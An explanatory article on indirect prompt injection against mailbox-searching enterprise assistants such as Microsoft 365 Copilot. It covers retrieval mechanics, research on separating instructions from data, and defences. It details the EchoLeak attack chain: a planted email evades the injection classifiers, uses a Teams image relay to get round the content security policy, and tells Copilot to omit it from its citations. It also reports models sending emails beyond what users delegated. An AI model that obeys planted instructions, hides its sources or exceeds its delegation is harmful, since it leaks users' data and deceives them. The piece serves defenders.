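# Email as instructions: how outside messages steer enterprise AI assistants that search a mailbox, and how to defend against it

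## How an assistant answers questions from a company mailbox

An enterprise AI assistant answers an employee's questions using the organisation's email, files, chats and calendars. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini in Workspace are two examples. Each relies on a language model, a system that reads text and generates a continuation, which in this case is the assistant's answer or next action. Training gives the model general facts but not a particular company's rules, so the assistant first searches the company's records and passes the model whatever looks relevant.

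Email makes this arrangement risky because anyone who has an employee's address can put text into the records that the assistant searches. A model may treat a sentence in that text as an instruction to carry out, and it may be reading the employee's confidential messages at the same time. How likely this is, and what the people who build, configure or assess an assistant can do about it, depends a good deal on how the search works. The example below follows one ordinary question from an employee through the whole process: "What is our parental leave policy?"

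### Before the question: building the index

Engineers call this general technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the context before the model answers. The context is all the text the model reads for one response, including the developer's system instructions, the employee's question, the earlier conversation and the retrieved passages. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to a Facebook research team in 2020.

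The assistant searches the mailbox and gives the model only selected passages. Google's *Workspace Intelligence*, a white paper on the search system behind Gemini in Workspace, says that including all of a company's data would overwhelm the space available for context and slow the answer too much. The search system therefore has to choose a few passages out of many thousands, and most of the work behind that choice happens before anyone asks a question.

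Software first cuts each message or document into chunks, which the system indexes and retrieves as units. Suppose the HR department's January announcement covers office closures, pensions and parental leave. If the whole announcement is one chunk, a search for the leave policy also retrieves the text on closures and pensions. If every sentence is a chunk, the search may retrieve "This rises to 20 weeks for multiple births" without the rest of the paragraph, which explains it. Mu and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which large chunks scatter the model's attention and small ones break up the meaning. Chunk size also has a hard limit, because the model that processes the chunks accepts only so much text at a time. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that takes at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

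That second model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings are meant to have embeddings that are close together, so "parental leave" and "time off after a birth" should be close even though they share no words. The embeddings go into the index, the searchable store built from email, files and chats. Most current systems also keep an ordinary word index and combine the two kinds of search, because exact matching still works better for things like invoice numbers.

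### From the question to the answer

When the employee presses Enter, the system computes an embedding of her question and compares it with those in the index. It scores each chunk by semantic similarity, which is how close the two embeddings are. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 to 1. The system keeps up to a fixed number K of the highest-scoring chunks; Chang and colleagues use five in their experiments. Many systems then reorder this shortlist with a re-ranker, a slower and more precise model.

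Here is what the comparison might look like for a handful of chunks in her mailbox. The scores are invented.

| Chunk | Author | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph on parental leave in the January announcement | HR department | 0.84 |
| "Updated guide to parental leave" | Unknown outside sender | 0.81 |
| Reply about covering for a colleague on leave | Her manager | 0.73 |
| Newsletter item on family benefits | Insurance broker | 0.66 |
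| Notice about the car park | Facilities team | 0.09 |

With K = 3, the model receives the first three. The similarity score compares two texts and doesn't use the author column, so a stranger's message about parental leave can score as high as one from the HR department. A real product may add other signals, some of which concern people, but the basic method can't distinguish the official answer from an imitation.

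The system also checks permissions, so that only chunks the employee may read can reach the context. Microsoft calls its results "security trimmed" for this reason. The check keeps a colleague's salary review out of her answer, but it doesn't consider who wrote a text, which is the concern with email. It therefore lets through the message in the second row of the table, because the stranger addressed it to her and she is entitled to read it.

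Next the assistant places the selected chunks in the context with the question and the system instructions, and the model generates a continuation. For this question, the continuation would normally be a short answer with links to the source messages. It could also be a call to a tool, which is a function the assistant runs outside the model, for instance to open a file or create a calendar entry. Some answers and tools open an outbound channel, which is any route by which the assistant's output can cause data to leave the organisation, such as an image request, a sent email or running code.

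Newer assistants do not always stop at one search. Google says its system can start further rounds of queries on its own if the first results lack depth. Patton (2026), in *A closer look at Work IQ*, describes tools that let Copilot search, open and find content when a request is vague or the material is old. A single question about leave may therefore lead to several searches, some worded by the assistant rather than the employee, and each search can bring up an unwelcome message.

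### What Microsoft 365 Copilot searches

Microsoft currently lists the sources for Copilot's answers as the user's work data, the public web and anything the user attaches. Work data covers emails, files, chats and meetings, along with information about people and projects. Microsoft's name for the layer that supplies it is Work IQ, and for users with the paid add-on licence it is on by default, with a button to turn it off. (The product's own name is in flux. Microsoft (2026) began renaming the Microsoft 365 Copilot app "Microsoft Copilot" in August, and its documentation now uses both names.)

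Copilot follows a sequence similar to the general one. It takes the user's prompt and gathers related material through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives Microsoft's programs access to a customer's emails, chats and documents. Microsoft calls this step grounding. Copilot then sends the prompt, with this material added, to the language model. According to Microsoft's account of the index, once the model has responded, Copilot consults Graph and the index again for post-processing, a step the simple pipeline lacks, before it returns the answer, and possibly a command, to the app.

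The index combines word matching with embeddings and has two levels. The organisation-wide level holds text-based files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The personal level holds material that the individual user works with, and Microsoft lists the user's mailbox as supported at this level. Microsoft creates the index automatically, and administrators cannot disable it. They can exclude a SharePoint site, but only from the organisation-wide level, so the exclusion does not affect anyone's mail.

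Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent in places, which makes it harder to work out what an outsider can reach. The text of the indexing page describes personal indexes as coming "in time", but the table on the same page lists mailboxes as already supported. The table excludes shared and delegated mailboxes, such as those used by teams or executives' assistants. Yet Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook*, updated in October 2026, includes both among the mailboxes on which Copilot's Outlook features work. Both pages may be correct, since an Outlook feature could read a shared mailbox without the semantic index, but an administrator with a busy shared inbox should test this rather than rely on the documentation. Copilot in Outlook cannot access messages encrypted with S/MIME or Microsoft's Double Key Encryption.

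Much of the retrieval process is not public. Microsoft's documentation of the index omits the embedding model, the chunk size and the number of passages that reach the language model. The closest thing to a figure is Patton's phrase "a bounded set of relevant candidates". Microsoft discloses that ranking draws on signals about the user and the user's close network. This could well push a stranger's message down the list, but nobody outside the company can tell how far without the weights. Microsoft also does not say how soon the index takes in a new email. Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the researchers behind EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Copilot by email, did not know which embedding model Copilot used. Customers therefore have to learn how the search behaves by planting harmless test messages and asking ordinary questions.

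### The same design at Google

Gemini in Workspace works similarly. Google states that its search layer, Workspace Intelligence, searches Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat and finds only content the user already has permission to see. It computes embeddings in the background, so a search for "Q3 revenue projections" can find a document titled "Fall Financial Estimates". It also gives a higher rank to items related to the user's recent activity, such as a file the user has just discussed in a chat.

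Gemini differs from Copilot in two ways that affect the mailbox. First, Google ranks email, documents and chats together in a single pass. This is a sensible way to find the best passage in any of them, but it also means that an email from a stranger competes with the official leave policy in Drive for places on the same list. Google does not say whether the official document has any advantage beyond its relevance. Second, administrators can switch Gmail off as a source that Gemini actively searches, which benefits the customer but removes some features. Users can still ask about an item that is open on the screen.

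### A store that strangers can write to

Engineers developed much of this technology for curated collections, such as product manuals and policy libraries. In a policy library, people need to be granted access before they can edit. Each document has an owner, so readers know whom to tell about an error, and new versions replace old ones. To plant a false policy, an attacker must first get into an account that has permission to edit.

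A mailbox has no such gate. It is meant to accept text from people the owner has never met, and they need only an address. Chang and colleagues assume that an attacker can add one item to the collection. They argue that this is realistic wherever unverified parties can write, and email is one of their two examples. Spam and phishing filters offer some protection, and Google claims that its protections block the vast majority of threats before they reach users. But a conventional filter has little to detect in a polite message about parental leave with no malicious link or attachment.

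The owner's caution also gives less protection than it used to. Years of security training have taught employees not to open suspicious mail, but an assistant can read a message that nobody has opened. Microsoft does not list opening a message as a condition for indexing it, though it does not explicitly say that unopened mail is indexed. Copilot does process unopened mail in one Outlook feature, which, according to Microsoft, can review emails "as they arrive" and assign each a priority. EchoLeak also required no particular action from the recipient beyond continuing to use Copilot.

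Outside email here means a message written by someone outside the organisation, including its text when an employee quotes or forwards it. If the employee's manager forwards the broker's newsletter with "FYI" at the top, the sender is a trusted colleague, but a stranger wrote nearly every word. Once the system has cut the message into chunks, a chunk from the middle may carry no sign of the broker. Such a chunk has lost its provenance, the record of who wrote a text and how it reached the index.

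### Indirect prompt injection

The unknown sender in the table could have written a false leave policy, which would give the employee a wrong answer. More seriously, the message could contain instructions for the assistant, such as to look up something confidential and include it in a link. This is indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that a model will later read while serving someone else. Microsoft calls it a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA, and distinguishes it from direct injection, in which the user types the manipulative instruction. The victim of an indirect attack is the user, who in this case asked about parental leave and has no reason to suspect that anyone else influenced the answer.

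In an early demonstration, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that instructions planted in material a model would retrieve could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat and the researchers' own test applications built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Those systems are long out of date, and the paper can't tell us how often a current assistant would obey such instructions. Its lasting contribution is the observation that an attacker needs access only to something the assistant will read, not to the assistant itself.

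The user's permissions limit the damage because, as Microsoft points out, an assistant following an injected instruction can access only the data that the user can. That might be a modest amount for a new recruit, but for a finance director it includes most of the company's highly sensitive data.

An attack of this kind has to succeed at two steps, which need to be measured separately. The exposure rate is the share of user questions for which the attacker's text is retrieved into the context. The compliance rate is the share of those cases in which the model follows the attacker's instruction. If a message is retrieved for 10% of an employee's questions and the model follows the instruction in half of those cases, the attack succeeds on 5% of her questions. Reducing either rate to zero would stop the attack. But neither rate is fixed, because an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and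 changes the attack in response, will try to raise both. Google says indirect prompt injection is not the kind of technical problem that can be solved and then left behind.

Published tests often measure only the second rate. Chang and colleagues criticize many earlier experiments for placing the hostile text in the "latest email" and having the user ask about the latest email, which made retrieval certain. This setup is a fair test of some real requests, such as summarizing a thread, where the model receives the whole thread regardless of similarity. It overstates the danger for the question about parental leave, because the hostile message must first outrank the legitimate ones.

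## Why a model may follow instructions found in retrieved email

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each choice depends on the text in its context, including any sentences a stranger wrote in a retrieved email. People who call such an email "executable" mean that its words change what the model writes next, and sometimes which tools it calls, not that the email runs as a program does on a processor. The model's output may be an answer the employee reads or a tool call that ordinary software carries out, so a sentence in an email can cause a file to be opened or a message to be sent.

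A model can follow instructions in an email even when no attacker is involved. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, simulated an email client using one of Microsoft's small Phi-3 models. The system instructions ruled out acting on requests found in emails, and the user asked only for a summary. One ordinary email, signed Daniel, described a team-building event and asked for a reply to confirm receipt. The model called the function that sends email, acting on Daniel's request as if it had come from the user.

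Several causes contribute to this behaviour, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

### Everything arrives as one sequence

The model receives its context as one sequence of tokens. Some parts of that sequence deserve much more trust than others, but *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that the same layers of the model process all of them.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out the arithmetic. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its own internal embedding (separate from the embeddings used for search). The word "send" gets the same numbers in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's email. At each layer, the model then updates its working state by taking a weighted sum over the tokens it has read:

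update = sum of (weight × content) over trusted tokens + sum of (weight × content) over untrusted tokens

The design does not force the second sum to zero, and it shouldn't, because a model that gave an email no weight could not summarize it. Any instructions in the email can affect the answer by the same route as its facts.

Developers put markers in the sequence to show where the user's words end and a tool's output begins. The model learns what these markers mean in training, but it also learns other clues to who is speaking. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the markers matter. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker.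 When they relabelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output, the style of the text largely overrode the label. In all four models they tested, the classifier still gave a 76–88% probability that the text came from a user and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

A model also seems more likely to follow a planted command when the command registers as a user's words. In 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak a file while it summarized a webpage, the success rate was 2% where the command registered least as a user's words and 70% where it registered most. All four models in the relabelling test were open models of moderate size, so the figures may not apply to the larger commercial models behind enterprise assistants. Still, email looks like a hard case, because people ask a colleague for a file in much the same words they would use to ask an assistant.

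### Training rewards following instructions

After its first round of training, a model mostly continues whatever text it receives. Developers make it useful by training it further on requests paired with good responses. Zverev and colleagues note that this training produced chatbots whose instructions can appear anywhere in the input. A user may paste in a form and ask the model to complete it as directed, or paste in a customer's email and say "do what she asks". A model that never followed instructions in pasted text would fail at both tasks.

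So training can't simply teach a model that only the user's own sentences count. It can teach an order of priority among sources, and developers now do this. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested as agents obeyed an ordinary planted command in 0–2% of runs, although one smaller model did so in 26%. That's a large improvement on Daniel's email. Ye and colleagues attribute it mainly to models recognizing familiar attacks, and cite work in which human testers routinely broke models with near-perfect benchmark scores. This is an interpretation, and there may be several causes. If it is broadly right, a low rate of obeying known attack wording is weak evidence that a model will resist a message that reads like an ordinary office request.

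### Retrieval makes a passage look authoritative

In a typical RAG system, the developer instructs the model to base its answer on the retrieved passages, so it is reasonable for the model to treat a passage as a source of facts about the company.

Many true facts about a company are also directions. An employee can read "Leave requests go to the HR service desk" as a description of the procedure, and an assistant can use it to decide where to send a request. A stranger can therefore write a false sentence of this kind without writing anything that looks like a command. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, write that models often trust retrieved content implicitly because it arrives by a path the system controls, and Mu and colleagues describe the generator's "over-trust" of its context. Neither work isolates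 this effect experimentally, so its size is uncertain. The search step provides no basis for the trust, because a similarity score doesn't measure whether a message's author knows the policy or has the authority to set it.

### Permission to read and authority to direct

The permission check doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only what the employee may read. No step in the basic pipeline checks whether a text's author may give instructions to the employee's assistant, so the problem would remain even if an administrator set every permission in the company correctly.

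*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related case, in which the attacker is a provider who controls only the text attached to its own product and has no access to the user's data and no extra permissions. The paper states the principle that permission to publish content does not imply authority to direct the user's agent. With GPT-5 as the assistant, instructions in the product text raised the rate at which users approved the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The users were themselves language models, so these figures are a poor guide to how often people would agree, but they do show that an assistant can serve an outsider's aims while every access control works as intended.

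Security engineers have long called a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges induces it to use them on their behalf. Suppose a shared printing service can write to the company's billing file, but ordinary users cannot. A user asks the service to save a print log and gives the billing file's name as the destination. If the service checks only its own permissions, it overwrites the billing records for someone who could not have changed them directly. Similarly, an assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email uses the employee's access to do what the stranger wants.

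The printing service can be fixed because each request comes from an identifiable user, whose permissions the service can check before it writes. It is much harder to tell whose request a language model's tool call represents, because the employee's question, the developer's instructions and five people's emails all influence the call. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He recommends that organisations plan to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and that they consider another technology where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

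### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Many security professionals first understand prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and its programmer builds each query by pasting whatever the visitor types into a line of SQL. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change the query, and may be able to read or delete the whole customer table.

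Parameterised queries prevent this. The program gives the database a query with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database treats that text as a name to look for and never runs it as a command, whatever characters it contains, so the protection also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives a similar example from hardware, where a processor can mark regions of memory as non-executable and refuse to run anything stored there.

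A prompt template can look like a parameterised query, but it does not separate instructions from data in the same way. The developer writes fixed instructions, leaves a labelled space for the email, and adds a sentence telling the model to treat everything in the space as data. The model still has to interpret the labels and that sentence as text. A database parses commands and compares values in separate operations, while a model, as David C puts it, has only the "next token". He concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

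Pant and colleagues try to turn this into a theorem. They consider an observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − D)

where D, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With D = 0.9, even a perfect observer would be wrong 5% of the time. They add that training covers a finite number of examples, while there is no limit to the ways of rewording or re-encoding a message, so good behaviour on the examples can't certify the rest.

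The second argument seems stronger to me than the first would be alone, though neither estimates how often attacks succeed.

Instructions and emails clearly overlap in their raw embeddings because they share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that they also overlap in the later layers, where context has changed the representations. Their result also does not cover models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models with hard limits on which tokens can influence which, or systems in which a program outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead. Anyone building an assistant around an ordinary model can use the last of these designs.

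### How well models separate instructions from data

Zverev and colleagues proposed the first quantitative measure of this separation. They gave a model a task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, together with some text to judge. Then they added an unrelated question, or probe, such as what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", is very unlikely to appear unless the model has answered the probe, so it serves as a witness. Each model saw the probe once among its instructions, where it should answer, and once in the data, where it should not. Two scores follow:

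- Separation = cases where the witness appears only when the probe is in the instructions ÷ all cases where it appears when the probe is in the instructions
- Utility = cases where the witness appears when the probe is in the instructions ÷ all cases

The test set has 9,160 items. This table gives separation and then utility, in per cent, for some of the nine models.

| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt found | After fine-tuning |
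|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 / 83.3 | 95.3 / 96.6 | not tested |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 / 86.0 | 49.8 / 74.0 | 98.4 / 51.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 / 36.7 | 92.4 / 15.3 | 95.0 / 30.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 / 84.8 | 30.8 / 86.2 | 97.0 / 69.2 |
| Average of the seven open models | 37.5 / 67.8 | 52.6 / 62.3 | 95.5 / 50.0 |

With a plain prompt, GPT-4 answered about 79% of the probes placed in the data, counting only those it could answer when they were given as instructions. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, perhaps because a small model struggles to do two things at once. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) made the models much better at separating instructions from data, but worse at following instructions they should have followed.

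These results are now out of date, and some were doubtful measurements even then. The plain-prompt test put the data in the slot for the user's message, where models learn to expect instructions. GPT-4 had also helped to write the test set, which may have made its score with the best prompt look better than it should. *SecOPD* (2026) warns of an error in the other direction, where a search for the witness word can count a model as obeying when it has only quoted the planted instruction. This is a serious problem when testing an email assistant, since a good summary will often repeat what a message asks for.

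Zverev and colleagues suspected that the solution would need a change in the models' architecture, and *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) later tested one. It gives data tokens different embeddings from instruction tokens by taking the numbers in each data token's embedding two at a time and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "send" in an email then starts out with different numbers from "send" in an instruction, and an outsider can't undo this by typing a marker. The researchers trained the altered models on ordinary examples that included no attacks.

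Separation was 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than in standard versions of the same models. Averaged across models, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. When the researchers gave planted instructions the unrotated embeddings, the model followed them nearly twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself caused the improvement.

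But the gains were uneven. In the altered Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could perfectly separate instruction tokens from data tokens at the first layer, but the model still failed on 41.3% of the injections in one benchmark, against 43.3% for the standard version. Evidently, a model can internally distinguish data from instructions and still follow instructions placed in the data. The experiments also used small models and single exchanges, and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

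### Why a capable model cannot just ignore requests in email

One might still expect better models to solve the problem, because a model that recognizes that a sentence comes from an email could treat it as information and never as an instruction. Zverev and colleagues use an email client as an example in which message contents should always count as data.

That rule works for an assistant that only summarizes. It breaks down once employees use the assistant to deal with their mail, because much legitimate email consists of requests that the recipient wants carried out. Suppose that an employee receives this message:

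"Please send me the current headcount by department before Thursday's budget meeting."

Two versions of an email have identical wording, but one is from the finance director at an employee's company and the other is from a consultant at another firm whom she has never met. What the assistant should do depends on the sender and on what the employee has asked for.

| Sender | She asks: "What came in this morning?" | She asks: "Answer routine requests about Thursday's budget meeting" |
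|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Report the request | Send the figures |
| Unknown consultant | Report the request | Report the request and send nothing |

Both messages contain the same imperative sentence, so a filter that examines only the wording must classify them the same way. If chunking has also removed the sender's name, and nothing else in the context differs, the model receives identical text in both cases. However capable it is, it can then treat the director and the consultant differently only by chance.

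According to *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), any authority that a user delegates to a source stays within the user's task and the policies that apply to it. If the director's email also asked for everyone's home address, the employee's instruction about routine requests wouldn't cover it. However, the paper also notes that blocking all influence from untrusted sources can stop the assistant from completing the task.

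Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this kind of judgement with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authorization to reply or made a neutral request. Two commercial-style classifiers for detecting injections could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

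The researchers then gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B a tool for sending email. When the user had asked for replies, it sent them in over 97% of cases. When the user had asked only for a summary, it should have sent none, but it replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those that claimed authority. The false claim of authority therefore made only a small difference. The model failed mostly by going beyond what the user had delegated, and a version trained to resist prompt injection did so even more often. The system instructions allowed action that matched "verifiable" company policy, which left some room for confusion. Llama 3.3 is also no longer a leading model, so the rates may well be lower in a current product.

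Stronger models still have this difficulty, however. In experiments that included models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that permission for one request in a message could carry over to another request in the same message, in up to 65% of cases. An automated attacker that manipulated the apparent context of a request also succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while fixed attacks had succeeded against the same assistant less than 1% of the time.

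They argue informally that no fixed policy can solve this. An attacker can always supply a false claim that would justify the action if it were true, such as "the department head has approved this refund". An assistant that accepts such claims will sometimes obey an attacker, but one that rejects them all will sometimes ignore a real approval. The argument only holds if the assistant can't check the claim. In a company it often could, by looking up the department head in the staff directory, consulting the mail server's record of where the message came from, or asking the employee before it sends anything. These checks don't rely on the body of the email, which the sender controls.

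## Tracing an attack from inbox to data loss: EchoLeak and ReLeak

Security researchers have twice shown that a stranger's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send an employee's confidential data out of the company. Aim Security, an AI security firm, published the first attack, EchoLeak, in June 2025. Cato Networks bought the firm that September, and on 3 December 2026 the same research team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks under the name ReLeak. Microsoft has fixed the vulnerabilities behind all of them. Most of the experiments described so far measured one step of an attack on a test system, whereas these researchers tested a commercial product and followed the data from the inbox to a server outside the company.

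### Four questions for mapping an attack

Anyone who builds or assesses an assistant can map this kind of attack by asking:

1. Who can write to the index?
2. What makes a stranger's text enter the context?
3. What private data is in the context already, or within the assistant's reach?
4. Which outbound channels exist?

When the employee asks about parental leave, the assistant searches an index that includes her mailbox. Anyone who has her address can add text to that part of the index by emailing her. The text enters the assistant's context if it resembles her question closely enough, or if she asks for a summary of its thread. The private data includes the other passages the search returned, her earlier conversation with the assistant, and anything the assistant's tools can open. Outbound channels are the hardest to list because they often belong to other software, such as the browser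 that displays the answer.

An attacker needs an outbound channel to steal an employee's data, but not to mislead her about leave, since the harm occurs when she reads the false answer. Closing every outbound channel would therefore stop the theft but not the false answers.

Willison's blog post *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, which takes its title from the researchers' report, gives a shorter list: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". For a mailbox, it helps to treat retrieval as a separate condition, because a hostile message can sit among thousands of others for months without the model reading it.

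### EchoLeak: from an email to an image request

The EchoLeak email could come from any address, according to Ravia, who heads the research team. It had to get past Microsoft's XPIA classifiers, programs meant to detect prompt injections before the language model reads them. The researchers wrote their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the classifiers let the message through. Ravia concedes that such an email is inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect.

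The message then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something it appeared to cover. The researchers had made it cover many topics, including leave of absence, so our employee's question might well have retrieved it.

Once in the context, the email instructed the model to find the most sensitive information there and add it to a web address. According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in the context, including the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched through Microsoft Graph, and details that Copilot loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. If the employee had used Copilot to draft a complaint about her salary and then asked about leave in the same conversation, a sentence from the draft could end up in the address. A web address holds only a modest amount of text, so this method is better suited to stealing a password or a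 sales figure than a whole mailbox.

The text added to the address leaks only when a computer requests that address. The request carries the full address to the server, and the server's owner can read the added text in the log. The researchers still had to make a computer inside the company's environment send that request.

The researchers first had to get past a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. The filter missed some ways of writing a link, but the employee would have had to click any link that got through. The researchers used an image instead, because a browser fetches images automatically when it displays a page.

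The browser refused to fetch it. Copilot's web page had a content security policy, which in this case listed the sites from which the browser could load images, and the attacker's server was not on the list. Several of Microsoft's own services were. The researchers discovered that part of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, would fetch an outside address when asked. So the browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the employee's data in the address. (The team first found a similar route through SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.)

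The email also included an instruction to the "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the references in its answer. Investigators therefore can't assume that the sources listed under an answer are a complete record of what the model read.

Two of the four protections that failed, the link filter and the content security policy, are conventional web software, and so is the Teams relay. Microsoft should be able to fix flaws in this software, since engineers know how to stop a web service from fetching arbitrary addresses, even if they don't know how to make a language model ignore every planted instruction.

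Ravia reports that the test email came up for questions on various topics, but gives neither an exposure rate nor a compliance rate. EchoLeak shows that the whole path worked, but a company can't use it to estimate how many of its employees' questions would have triggered the attack.

### What "zero-click" means

A zero-click attack does not require the victim to open a message, click a link or approve an action. Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application to cause concrete security damage.

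The employee still had to ask Copilot something, because the model did not read her mail until a request started a search. The question could be innocent, and she did not have to know that the attacker's email existed, but the search had to return it.

A hostile email that arrives on Monday may do nothing until Thursday, when the employee asks Copilot about leave. If the security team removes the email on Wednesday and the index drops it promptly, the attack fails. An employee who has a Copilot licence but never uses it is also safe from this path. Training employees to avoid suspicious links doesn't protect them, because they never see a link.

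Future attacks may not need the user to ask a question. Copilot already has an Outlook feature that prioritises messages as they arrive, without waiting for a question. EchoLeak did not use this feature, which may have no way to send data out if it only assigns priorities. Still, anyone assessing an assistant should check which of its functions run without a user's request.

An attack that needs one click isn't necessarily much safer than one that needs none. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which The Next Web describes as a way to steal emails, calendar entries and indexed files through Copilot's enterprise search. The victim had to click a link that carried the instructions to Copilot, so the attacker did not have to plant anything in the index. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, which is what employees learn to check for before they click, and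 filters that block suspicious addresses were unlikely to flag it.

### LLM scope violation

Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened inside the large language model (LLM). In such a violation, instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent.

Indirect prompt injection is the broader category, and Ravia himself says it is the best existing label for EchoLeak. The new term, scope violation, covers only cases where a stranger's text makes the assistant access somebody else's information. An email that makes Copilot tell the employee that parental leave lasts four weeks could be an injection, but the stranger has not obtained any company data. It becomes a scope violation if the email makes Copilot search her conversation for a salary and put it in a web address.

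Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged one to open files for it. This is the confused deputy problem again. Copilot read only what the employee could read, but used it for a purpose she had never approved.

The case for a separate term is that it gives defenders something more definite to look for. Ravia's example is the stack overflow, a memory error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted space. Once engineers had distinguished it from other memory errors, they could build a protection specifically for it. The EchoLeak email contained little attack wording for a classifier to detect. A scope check would have examined whether text from outside the company was directing the use of data from inside it, and the email would have stood out however politely it was written.

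Turning this into a rule is harder. Ravia writes that an email from outside should not be able to "relate to privileged data", which taken literally would rule out a lot of useful work. An employee who asks whether a broker's quote fits her department's budget wants the assistant to compare an outside email with an internal spreadsheet. The definition allows this if the user consents, but an assistant has to infer consent from a short request. "Compare this quote with our budget" is clear enough, but "Deal with the broker's questions" leaves it unclear whether the assistant may send him the budget.

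Aim also had a commercial interest in the new category, since the report that introduced it ends with an advertisement for Aim's own product against scope violations. The distinction is still useful for mapping an attack, but buyers should ask a vendor how its product decides what the user has consented to.

### How Microsoft responded to EchoLeak

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* dates the fix to May, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the public report to 11 June. EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard scale, and quotes Microsoft describing the flaw as "AI command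 injection". A CVSS score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much harm could follow, but not how often anyone has exploited it.

A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Aim's report had allowed the company to address the issue before it affected customers, that customers did not need to do anything, and that Microsoft was adding further layers of defence. A security specialist quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) thought both sides had handled the disclosure well.

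Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, while BeyondMachines reports a weaker claim, that there was no evidence of real-world exploitation. Outsiders can do little to check either claim. Copilot did not cite the email, so an employee would probably not have noticed the attack, and the absence of complaints is weak evidence that no one was affected. Microsoft's server records would be much better evidence, but only Microsoft can search them.

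To the researchers' knowledge, customers also could not have prevented EchoLeak through administrator settings or changes in employees' behaviour. Microsoft repaired the service centrally, so customers did not have to install an update, but until then they had to rely on a protection they could neither inspect nor adjust.

### ReLeak: the same way in

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three new zero-click chains that let an attacker steal data by sending an email. A chain is a set of weaknesses that an attacker exploits one after another, as in EchoLeak.

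The team found these with the help of AI agents, which they used to generate malicious prompts and test them against Copilot, according to Infosecurity Magazine. For EchoLeak, Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Fortune that he and his colleagues had needed about three months to work out how Copilot functioned. If agents can do a large part of such work, finding the next attack will take less work for criminals as well as researchers, although it isn't clear how much time the agents saved here.

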